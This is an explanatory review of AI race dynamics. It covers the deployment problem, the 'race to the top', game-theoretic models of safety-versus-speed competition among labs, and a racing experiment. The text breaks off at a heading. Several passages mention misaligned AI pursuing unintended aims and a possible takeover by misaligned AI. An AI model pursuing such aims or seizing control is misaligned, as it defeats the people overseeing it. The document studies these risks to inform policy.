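# Whether race conditions allow a safety-focused AI developer to stay both cautious and in front

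## The cautious leader and the race to the top

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. These frontier developers compete for customers, staff and money. Some of their leaders also say that much more powerful AI could do enormous harm, because someone might misuse it or because it might pursue aims its makers never intended. Researchers call a system with unintended aims "misaligned", and they call the work of preventing this problem "alignment".

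Many plans for managing the arrival of advanced AI rely on the leading developer being careful and far enough ahead to spend time on safety. Competition may not allow this, because safety work takes time and money, and a company that spends both on it may lose its lead. People who have studied the question disagree, partly about what rival developers want and partly about how much time and money safety requires.

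### The deployment problem

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the name "the deployment problem" to the question of what a careful developer should do with very powerful AI when others, perhaps less careful, are close behind. The developer may cause a catastrophe itself if it presses on, but somebody with fewer scruples may cause one if it holds back. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine endangers everyone running.

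He worked through the problem using an imaginary company, Magma, which expects to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that can do most of the work of advancing science and technology) within a year. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. It spends that time trying to build a system that is both powerful and reliably aligned, guarding it against theft, and seeking deals with competitors that would ease the pressure on everyone. Even if Magma succeeds, other companies can still deploy something dangerous, so it uses its safe system to find and patch security holes, make alignment methods cheaper so that others will use them, and help an international body spot reckless projects.

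A plan like this requires the developer to have a lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match what the developer has now. The developer also has to know roughly how long that lead is, and be willing to use the time on safety rather than on getting further ahead.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has some data on the size of real leads, based on an index of capability that combines many test results. On that index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. But Magma's nearest rival would probably be another American company with a closed model, and the gaps between those companies look shorter. The Decoder's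 *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's figures, which show that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. A model can lose its place to its own maker's next release, so seven weeks is only a rough guide to how far one company leads another, but it is much shorter than a lead of six months to two years.

A developer's lead is harder to know than these figures suggest, because they cover only released models. A developer can see its own unreleased work but not its rivals'. One that holds back a strong model for more testing will look behind when it may be ahead, and the company at the top of the index may be days from losing its place to a model a rival has already trained. Karnofsky had the impression in 2022 that the companies held radically different views about which of them would matter in the end.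 That makes deals between them harder, since a company that expects to win sees little reason to share.

The leading company must also be willing to act cautiously. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans, labelled A to D, by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement, and Plan B a US government that helps to buy lead time. Only Plans C and D depend on what the leading company itself is willing to do. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* deals mainly with Plan C, which assumes that a responsible company is in front and that competitors will overtake it within one to twelve months. Its leaders will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but still lean towards carrying on. In Plan D the leading company may keep training stronger systems, and its safety team cannot stop it.

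The roadmap advises a company in Plan C to save its lead and use most of it late. The company keeps improving its models until they are capable enough, in principle, to automate both AI research and safety research, and then it pauses. By that time AI can do a great deal of the safety work, so a month's pause allows much more of it than a month's pause would today, and the researchers have more powerful systems to study. The company should keep a little of the lead in reserve, because the AI systems that take over the work will need time to do it safely. Even so, the roadmap says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of following this plan, because a few months is not enough time. It also says that real companies will probably do something much less reasonable.

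*What's the short timeline plan?* assumes even less room for delay. It imagines a company that sincerely expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. It offers some suggestions but says they are probably nowhere near sufficient. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* includes a possible ending in which Magma lets itself be overtaken. The AI2040 roadmap also considers this option, in which a company would stop improving its models, put everything into safety research, and give the results to whoever overtakes it. This would show governments that the company meant its warnings. The roadmap suggests that this might look like the obviously right choice in hindsight, but it expects chief executives to refuse.

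### Changing the rivals

Plans for a company acting on its own largely assume that its rivals are close behind and less careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a careful competitor can change its rivals. He starts from the race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals do or might. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls his alternative a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and leaving it to others, which he thinks could put it in the hands of authoritarian states. In this alternative, the race to the top, a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and safety becomes one of the things on which AI companies compete.

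*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes the mechanism more fully. Once a company publishes a safety technique, others can adopt it. Detailed public analysis of the risks helps society oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract good staff. Amodei writes that many recruits come to Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the press have a similar effect. He says explicitly that the theory does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

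This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and rivals can become interested in a practice without committing resources to it. Whether they copied Anthropic is a question of historical fact, separate from whether the theory is sensible.

Amodei admits to a tension in the race to the top. A leader influences other developers' standards more, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has handled this imperfectly and made many mistakes, and that at many points it gave up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. This concession is important because if a company can raise standards from second or third place, the race to the top gives it less reason to push the frontier forward. The case for leading then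 has to rest more heavily on the deployment problem, where a lead gives a developer more time.

Making an AI system safe can take extra time and money or reduce its performance, a burden usually called the alignment tax. Karnofsky discussed how a company can bear it in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. By then he had joined Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and the president, and he had a large financial stake in the company through her. He says some of the best people work at Anthropic because they want to take on this burden, and their talent gives the company the slack to do so. He adds that the company can also work to make the tax smaller, and compares this to solar power, which took years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on price. His example from AI is Anthropic's Constitutional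 Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. They took a good deal of effort to get working, and more to make cheap enough for other companies to adopt easily.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, presented Karnofsky with the sceptic's argument that competition keeps getting fiercer, and that in a couple of years Anthropic might have to spend nearly everything it has on keeping up. Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility". He thought some company's advantage could instead compound until it pulled far ahead, and he did not know whether Anthropic would still be at the frontier in a few years.

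Many people who worry about AI risk reject this approach. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful-but-careful AI projects among its four main kinds of intervention, but notes that its readers often assume such projects do more harm than good. They reason that every developer would prefer to go slower and races only because the others do, so a careful company that joins in makes things worse for everyone.

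Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he thinks this picture of the industry is wrong because too many of the players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. If Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, he said, they would be delighted and would find it easier to hire people who want to win. He also thinks that if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow slightly, but the world would be worse off on balance.

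If he is right, rivals who would welcome a slowdown will not copy it, though they may well copy a filter that costs little and pleases recruits. So the race-to-the-top theory looks most believable for safety measures that a company can make cheap, and much less believable for the months of waiting that the deployment problem is about.

### Three ways to lose

Competitors could overtake a cautious leader. Its caution delays it by months, it loses customers and staff as a result, and before long its rivals have no need to match it. The leader could also keep its place by giving up its caution, perhaps without ever deciding to. Each cut in testing looks small and has a good reason behind it, but the cuts add up until the leader is much like the company it set out to keep from leading.

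In the remaining way to lose, the leader stays careful and ahead, but this makes little difference because a less careful company builds the same thing a few weeks later. The leader's restraint does not delay that company and affects only what the leader has managed to do by then. How bad this is depends on whether safe AI systems can hold off dangerous ones. Karnofsky is fairly hopeful that they can, and told 80,000 Hours that the side with 90 percent of the resources usually wins. In 2022 he had also allowed that attack might be so much easier than defence that defenders would lose even with several times the resources.

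A small sum shows how quickly a lead can go. Suppose a developer leads by four months, the average gap Epoch found between closed and open-weight models. It spends two extra months on care with each new generation of models, its rivals spend none, and everybody otherwise works at the same speed. After one generation the lead is two months, and after two it is gone. More generally, a lead of L months shrinks after n generations to

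L − n × (c − r − g)

where c is the leader's extra care per generation in months, r is the extra care its rivals take, and g is whatever the leader gains on them per generation by building faster. If the leader's work helps its rivals along, g is negative.

| Starting from a four-month lead | Lead lost per generation | Generations until it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Two months of care, rivals take none | 2 months | 2 |
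| The same care costs only half a month | 0.5 months | 8 |
| Rivals take one month of care | 1 month | 4 |
| Rivals take two months of care | none | the lead lasts |
| Better staff save the leader one month | 1 month | 4 |
| The leader's work saves its rivals half a month | 2.5 months | fewer than 2 |

The figures are invented, apart from the starting lead, but the rows correspond to beliefs held in this debate. Karnofsky's hopes are reflected in the rows where care takes less time and where good staff make up part of the delay. Amodei's are reflected in the rows where rivals also start to take care, and the last row shows the tension he admits to. If the lead were seven weeks instead of four months, the leader would lose it before finishing its first two months of care.

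The two strategies conflict. Plan C has the company save its lead for one long pause near the end, while the race to the top requires it to be visibly careful now so that others have an example to follow. A company that takes two months over every model will have no lead left for the long pause unless its rivals have begun to do the same. Safety measures that took little work would remove much of the conflict. But Karnofsky warned in 2022 that making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work, and different work, than making it safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. Even if full safety added only about ten percent to the effort, he thought the position would be nerve-wracking because so many developers could decline to do the extra work. The AI2040 roadmap likewise predicts that if the alignment tax stays high, competitors who are racing hard will turn down the solution when the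 leader offers it.

Amodei's position has moved in a direction that fits how short the leads are. In September 2026 he came out for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. No lead in Epoch's averages is that long, so one company could not gain that time by waiting alone. Of the three steps he proposes, Anthropic committed on its own to the one that does not itself require waiting, which is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. He leaves limits on the pace of progress to agreement among companies and then among governments, and he argues that a coordinated slowdown would let developers keep their commercial advantage. Karnofsky, too, sees no way to get the risk really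 low without government policy.

The cautious leader looks viable if a developer accepts months of delay for safety and is still at or near the front a year later, or if rivals adopt burdensome practices they had earlier declined. It looks likely to fail if testing gets shorter as leads shrink, if companies weaken their promises when a competitor catches up, or if rivals release an equally capable model while the careful company waits. Mathematical models of races can show which assumptions lead to which result, and the AI models and training runs that developers held back in 2026 come closest to a direct test. A company's description of its own sacrifices is weaker evidence than either. Karnofsky advises looking at the decisions a company has made and putting little weight on any single promise.

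## What mathematical models of the race predict

A mathematical model of a race represents the companies as players who want a prize, fear a disaster and decide how fast to go. Economists usually solve such a model by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. All the players may still be worse off in an equilibrium than they would be if they all chose differently, and in several models of the AI race they are much worse off.

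### A race with a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and much of the later work starts from it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions do not reduce the risk.

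Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At enmity 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to firms. A firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if coming first is not worth far more than coming second, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy.

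Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the runner-up can expect s × (1 − e). The runner-up could win instead by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and it would then expect about s − Δ. Cutting pays when

s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e

The leader can therefore raise its safety only to Δ / e, the gap divided by the enmity, before the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ / e. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. If enmity is 0.5, the same gap supports safety of 0.6. Complete safety requires a gap at least as large as the enmity.

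The leader always wins this race, but competition makes it give up its caution. This is the second of the three ways to fail described earlier.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that all the teams see the same danger, but Karnofsky doubts that real rivals do. If the model is extended to include a runner-up that ignores the danger, that team takes no precautions, and the leader can win only by keeping its own safety below the gap. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety would be just under 0.3 however low the enmity was, so friendly relations help only if the rival also sees the danger.

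The paper also models races with more teams and with different amounts of information. The table gives the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

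Extra teams make it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. The average gap between the top two falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. More surprisingly, information about the teams' positions can make the race more dangerous. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. A team that knows nothing about anyone's position, including its own, has less reason to do so, because it would only slightly improve its chances while adding risk in every case where it would have won anyway. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, for instance, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own position.

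*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who copy whichever strategy has been most successful, rather than teams that calculate their best move. If a disaster occurs, the developers who took the risk lose their gains. In a short race with an intermediate level of risk, everyone would do better if all developed safely, yet unsafe development still spreads. Later experiments looked for this pattern in human players.

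### Firms that can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot react to each other, whereas frontier developers watch each other's releases and can change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment.

Each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a probability of disaster per unit of time, which never falls as the distance above the threshold grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

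A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Suppose they start level on the safety threshold and both pace, which here means moving at speed g. Profits grow at g × (α − β) without any risk, and each firm's future is worth, per unit of today's profit,

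1 / (r − g × (α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard λ works like extra discounting, so racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. Joint pacing pays more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when

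λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

The left side is the danger the firms avoid, and the right side is the growth they give up together. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, at rate (1 − g) × α, because its rival's capability keeps growing and reduces its profit. These two cutoffs produce three regions. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing at least briefly, even against a rival that never slows.

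One of the paper's examples sets α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. The outcome is worth 1 / 2.5 = 0.400 if both firms pace and 1 / 2.9 = 0.345 if both race. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but if each expects the other to race, both race.

Under the pacing strategy, whichever firm is behind always races. The leader may race a little further, but then holds back until the safety threshold or its rival catches up. It pauses while above the threshold and moves at speed g while on it. Once the firms are level, if they are not too far above the threshold, they wait for it to catch up and then advance along it together.

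In the example, a leader starts on the threshold with a small lead of 0.1 and has these options:

| What the leader does | What the rival does after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Races | 0.345 |
| Holds to the threshold until the rival catches up | Paces | 0.370 |
| Holds to the threshold until the rival catches up | Races, and so does the leader | 0.340 |

The leader gains far more if its rival matches its restraint than it loses if the rival ignores it. With these numbers, a leader would hold back if it thought the chance of a match was above about 17 percent. The parameters are invented, so the exact percentage means little, but restraint can be worthwhile even when the leader is unsure what its rival will do. Karnofsky thinks rivals would be delighted by a slowdown, which amounts to claiming that the chance of a match is very low.

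The leader loses its lead however the rival responds, and pacing succeeds here by making the two developers equal. The follower's rush to catch up adds no danger because, in the model, the hazard depends only on the most capable system. This assumption favors pacing, because a less careful company's copy of the same system could be more dangerous than the original.

If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the firms race, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be too dangerous. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing forever stops being an equilibrium. Safety research could therefore help a cautious leader by shortening the wait, though no firm in this model can make the threshold rise faster.

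### Hidden progress and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh also considered companies that train strong models internally and reveal them later. Each firm keeps pacing because it knows that cheating would make its rival start racing. A firm that can hide its progress for a time L builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same. By the paper's formula, cheating is then worth 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L), where L is the delay. With no delay that is 0.345, less than the 0.400 from pacing. The two are equal at a delay of about 0.61 units of time, by which point the cheating firm has a hidden lead of 0.3. With any longer delay, joint pacing collapses. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, because a firm then prefers not to race even if its rival does.

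This gives firms a selfish reason to let outsiders see their internal models. The paper mentions embedded evaluators as one way to do so, and Amodei has committed Anthropic to that kind of access. Armstrong's finding that information makes races more dangerous seems to contradict this result because the two models deal with different uses of information. In Armstrong's model, a team learns how close its rival is and can only respond by cutting its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the slower pace and can punish it if it isn't.

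*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models two firms that each advance until they decide to stop permanently. After a firm stops, its technology still earns money but adds no new risk. A firm wants to continue as long as another step would raise its profit by a larger proportion than it raises the hazard. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

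If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. Distrust can also lead to disaster, even when the rival is not reckless, if the leader thinks it probably is. In a simplified version of the model, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and when trust is high, two rational firms very rarely race forever. This question of trust is close to the disagreement between Amodei and his critics about what the other companies are like.

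Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, making it easier to detect whether a rival has stopped can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, though still faster detection restores it. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to let the rival stop first and keep advancing in the meantime.

### What one lab achieves alone

These models describe incentives without measuring them in months or percentages. The economist Gan (2026) gives such figures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* for three equal labs in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain.

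In this model, each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. Safety research takes a fixed 5 percent, and the resulting knowledge lowers the risk of disaster at every later level of capability. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to build up but also means more months with dangerous systems in use. A disaster at any lab wipes out every lab's potential gains. If there is no disaster, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning it.

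A lab deciding whether to wait another month compares the hazard it avoids with what it loses by arriving later. With N labs, it accepts the delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The N in the first term appears because a lab counts only its own share of the loss its speed may cause. The second term is the prize it hopes to take from the others. With three labs, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 0.083. A common rule that sets one research share for all the labs needs only 0.0025, because it counts everyone's losses and one of them gets the prize in any case.

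In this model, the racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they spend 0.06 percent, take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. Spending more on safety reduces the risk less than slowing down does. If every lab must put a quarter of its compute into safety but can still choose its speed, the labs race harder and the risk falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the same safety spending under a common rule. An agreement that audits safety but doesn't limit speed, like the White House Accord of September 2026, does not slow the labs in this model.

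Gan also models the case where only one lab holds back and the other two respond in their own interest. The first, second and last columns below give his results. The third and fourth follow from his formulas for arrival dates and the odds of winning.

| Restrained lab's research share | Catastrophe risk | Months it arrives behind its rivals | Its chance of the prize | Risk if all three did the same |
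|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 75% | 0 | 33% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 10 | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 14 | 14% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 49 | 1% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 percent of the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that the same restraint would achieve if every lab adopted it. That reduction is still substantial, but the lab loses its place at the front. Its rivals slow down only a little. Even when the restrained lab almost stops, they cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute.

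Gan states that the percentages are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research and then chooses κ to produce that result, so the model does not independently predict a race of that speed. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the common rule still helps, but it lowers the risk by only 21 points, to 3.8 percent. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would increase the danger, because they would spend longer with risky systems without getting better at handling them.

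### More competitors and credible promises

Whether rivals slow down when one firm is cautious depends on how the prize is divided in the model. In Gan's model, a little restraint by one lab leads rivals to slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and to speed up if it is comparatively small. His main example lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

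In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

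In the same account, one firm can make the whole race safer by convincingly committing to more safety and a slower pace, because its competitors should then slow down too. This is the most encouraging result for the race to the top, but it requires rivals to believe the commitment, and they may not believe a promise that the company can revise when a competitor catches up.

The model also bears on the complaint that a careful company should not have joined the race. An extra competitor normally makes things worse, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances. To do the same, a private company with investors would have to be cautious enough to make up for the pressure it adds, and remain so. In the model, a company that has joined the race also has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone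 reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Most of the models of competing labs assume that the players start level or treat the length of the lead as an abstract quantity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower, with the lead measured in months. The players are countries, but the arithmetic also applies to companies.

A follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Suppose its own research adds a each month and it also closes a fixed fraction δ of whatever gap G remains. While the gap is wide it learns a lot from the leader. As it gets closer there is less left to learn, and it has to rely on its own slower research. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

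ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δ × G / a

A leader can pause for (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u times its lead before the follower catches up, where u is the ratio of the follower's progress from learning from the leader to its progress from its own work. If four fifths of the follower's progress comes from learning, u is 4 and the leader can pause for about twice its lead, so a six-month lead allows a pause of about 12 months. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, u is 0 and each month of pause reduces the lead by a month, as in the earlier calculation of a shrinking lead.

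Those formulas treat research speed as constant. Gan also models a case in which compute grows and research accelerates, as in the model of the three labs. A follower that relies mostly on learning still takes 12 months to close a six-month gap, but one that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy it takes 4.4 months. The leading American companies are probably closer to the second case than a country with much less compute would be, so a leader among them should not count on the longer pause.

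If the follower races throughout, a 12-month pause by the leader for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and the leader still finishes first. This result assumes that the danger ends when the leader finishes, perhaps because it can then solve the deployment problem by using its AI to defend everyone. If the follower's race remains dangerous until it finishes too, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

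When the leader slows down also matters. A monthly limit on risk reduces the danger from the leader's own work, but it slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when systems are most capable. The follower then catches up with equally powerful but less safe systems, and the total risk rises from 80 to 97 percent. The 12-month pause instead comes at the start of takeoff, when AI has just automated machine learning engineering. This is close to when the AI2040 roadmap would have a responsible company use up its lead.

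In this model, the leader cannot slow down indefinitely. It needs to keep about 0.85 percent of its compute on capability research to stay ahead until it finishes. The 0.06 percent that suited three domestic labs under a common rule would let a foreign rival overtake them after about 13.6 months.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two countries, each of which either pauses or races. In one possible outcome, called "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. When the two are almost level and neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause, both race. A large lead thus makes it easier for the leader to be cautious, but it does not make the laggard pause too.

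### Why the models disagree

The models differ on whether a leader can be careful and stay ahead, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about disasters and about what a developer gives up for safety.

| Model | Can the leader be careful and stay in front? | Who loses in a disaster | What care costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, up to the gap divided by enmity | Every team | Each unit of safety takes a unit off the score |
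| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | It can be careful, but its rival draws level | Both firms | Waiting for safety to catch up |
| Gan, on three labs | No, unless a rule binds them all | Every lab | Less capability research, so later arrival |
| Gan, on two countries | Yes, for a limited time | Both countries | Months of lead |

In all four models, a disaster harms everyone, so shared danger alone does not determine whether developers hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how it can fail to deter anyone. The loss from a disaster appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe does not slow the race. The risk affects a player's decision only if that decision changes the risk. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up holds back because replacing a safer leader would raise the risk. In Fudenberg and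 Koh's, firms hold back because pacing together avoids the disaster entirely. A company will see no point in restraint if it believes that others will build the same system at the same time and with the same care whatever it does.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also count only their own lost profits, not the wider harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies cared about that harm too. A company whose leaders worry about everyone's safety should therefore slow down at lower levels of risk than these models suggest, though its rivals may still behave as the models predict, or less cautiously.

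The models also disagree about whether a large lead is good. In Armstrong's model, the leader is safer the further ahead it is, because it can take precautions without losing. But in Gan's model, the chance of a lead drives the three labs to race. They slow to the pace of the common rule if each publishes every capability finding at once, since none of them can then get ahead. The pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also end up level. A large lead looks most useful when nobody can make or check an agreement, but where firms can see and respond to each other's work, the safest outcomes in these models have no leader.

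How much the leader has to give up for safety may matter even more. In Gan's model of two countries, the leader can raise the share of its compute that goes to safety to 25 percent by serving fewer customers, without cutting its capability research. It keeps its full lead, and the risk falls from 80 to 57 percent if the danger ends when the leader finishes. This looks like the cautious leader that Amodei describes, and no rival has to cooperate. But compute in the model keeps doubling every six months however few customers the leader serves, while a real company has to pay for its chips with revenue or investors' money.

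## Experiments and evidence from other races

The mathematical models assume that developers weigh the size of the danger against the value of winning. Real people may not, and experiments can test this by paying participants to race against each other. Other evidence comes from fields where competitors have long had to choose between speed and care. None of this evidence involves a frontier AI developer, so its value depends on how closely the conditions match those in AI.

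### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned Han's earlier model of competing developers into an online game. They recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them. Each player acted for a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 people.

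In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see what the other did. A Safe move advances a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Each player also earns 1 point if both play Safe and 2 points if both play Unsafe. If only one plays Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 points and the other gets 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race has nine rounds. Whoever is further along at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

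A player who wins or ties may then suffer a "setback", which wipes out everything they earned in the race. Its probability is

maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds)

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers keep the points from their rounds, however recklessly they played.

Under these rules, whoever plays Unsafe more often always wins, because nothing else affects a player's position. No company in the game can win through better staff or cheaper safety, the advantages Karnofsky hopes for. The experiment therefore tests how people behave when caution always makes them lose ground, not whether a careful developer can stay in front.

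Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used the same payoffs in a follow-up, and a nine-round race shows how strong the temptation is. Two players who always play Safe get 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, so each expects 59. If one of them plays Unsafe in n rounds (at least one) and the other never does, the first expects

(109 + 1.4 × n) × (1 − p × n / 9)

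where p is the maximum risk. The first bracket adds up the prize, a point for each of the nine rounds and an extra 1.4 for each Unsafe one. The second is the chance of avoiding a setback.

| Unsafe rounds against a rival who always plays Safe | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 3 | 109 | 91 | 79 |
| 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

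Playing Unsafe in one round turns a tie with a careful rival into a win, and a player who then goes back to being careful keeps most of the gain. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one Unsafe round in nine brings an actual risk of only 10 percent, so the player expects about 99 points and the rival 8.6. Further Unsafe rounds add almost nothing to the player's expected score at the lowest level of risk and lower it at the other two.

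The temptation to play Unsafe mostly disappears if the careful player retaliates, for example by copying the rival's previous move. If the rival plays Unsafe once, early on, and Safe afterwards, the careful player makes up the half-step in the next round and the race ends in a tie. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, each player then expects 54 points, compared with 59 if the rival had never played Unsafe.

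Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival after opening either Safe or Unsafe. Always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three levels of risk. When the risk is 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to open Safe and then copy. At the two lower levels, the equilibrium strategies all open Unsafe. So a careful player needs a way to respond to an unsafe rival, and the only one available in the game is to play Unsafe too. That may be tolerable when a setback hurts one player, but it would be much worse if a disaster hurt everybody.

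The game also protects the runner-up from the leader's catastrophe, whereas a company slightly behind in AI would still suffer from it. At 90 percent, a copier facing a rival who always plays Unsafe stays half a step behind and collects 16.6 points over nine rounds without any risk. Drawing level by playing Unsafe throughout would earn only 6.8 points.

### How people played

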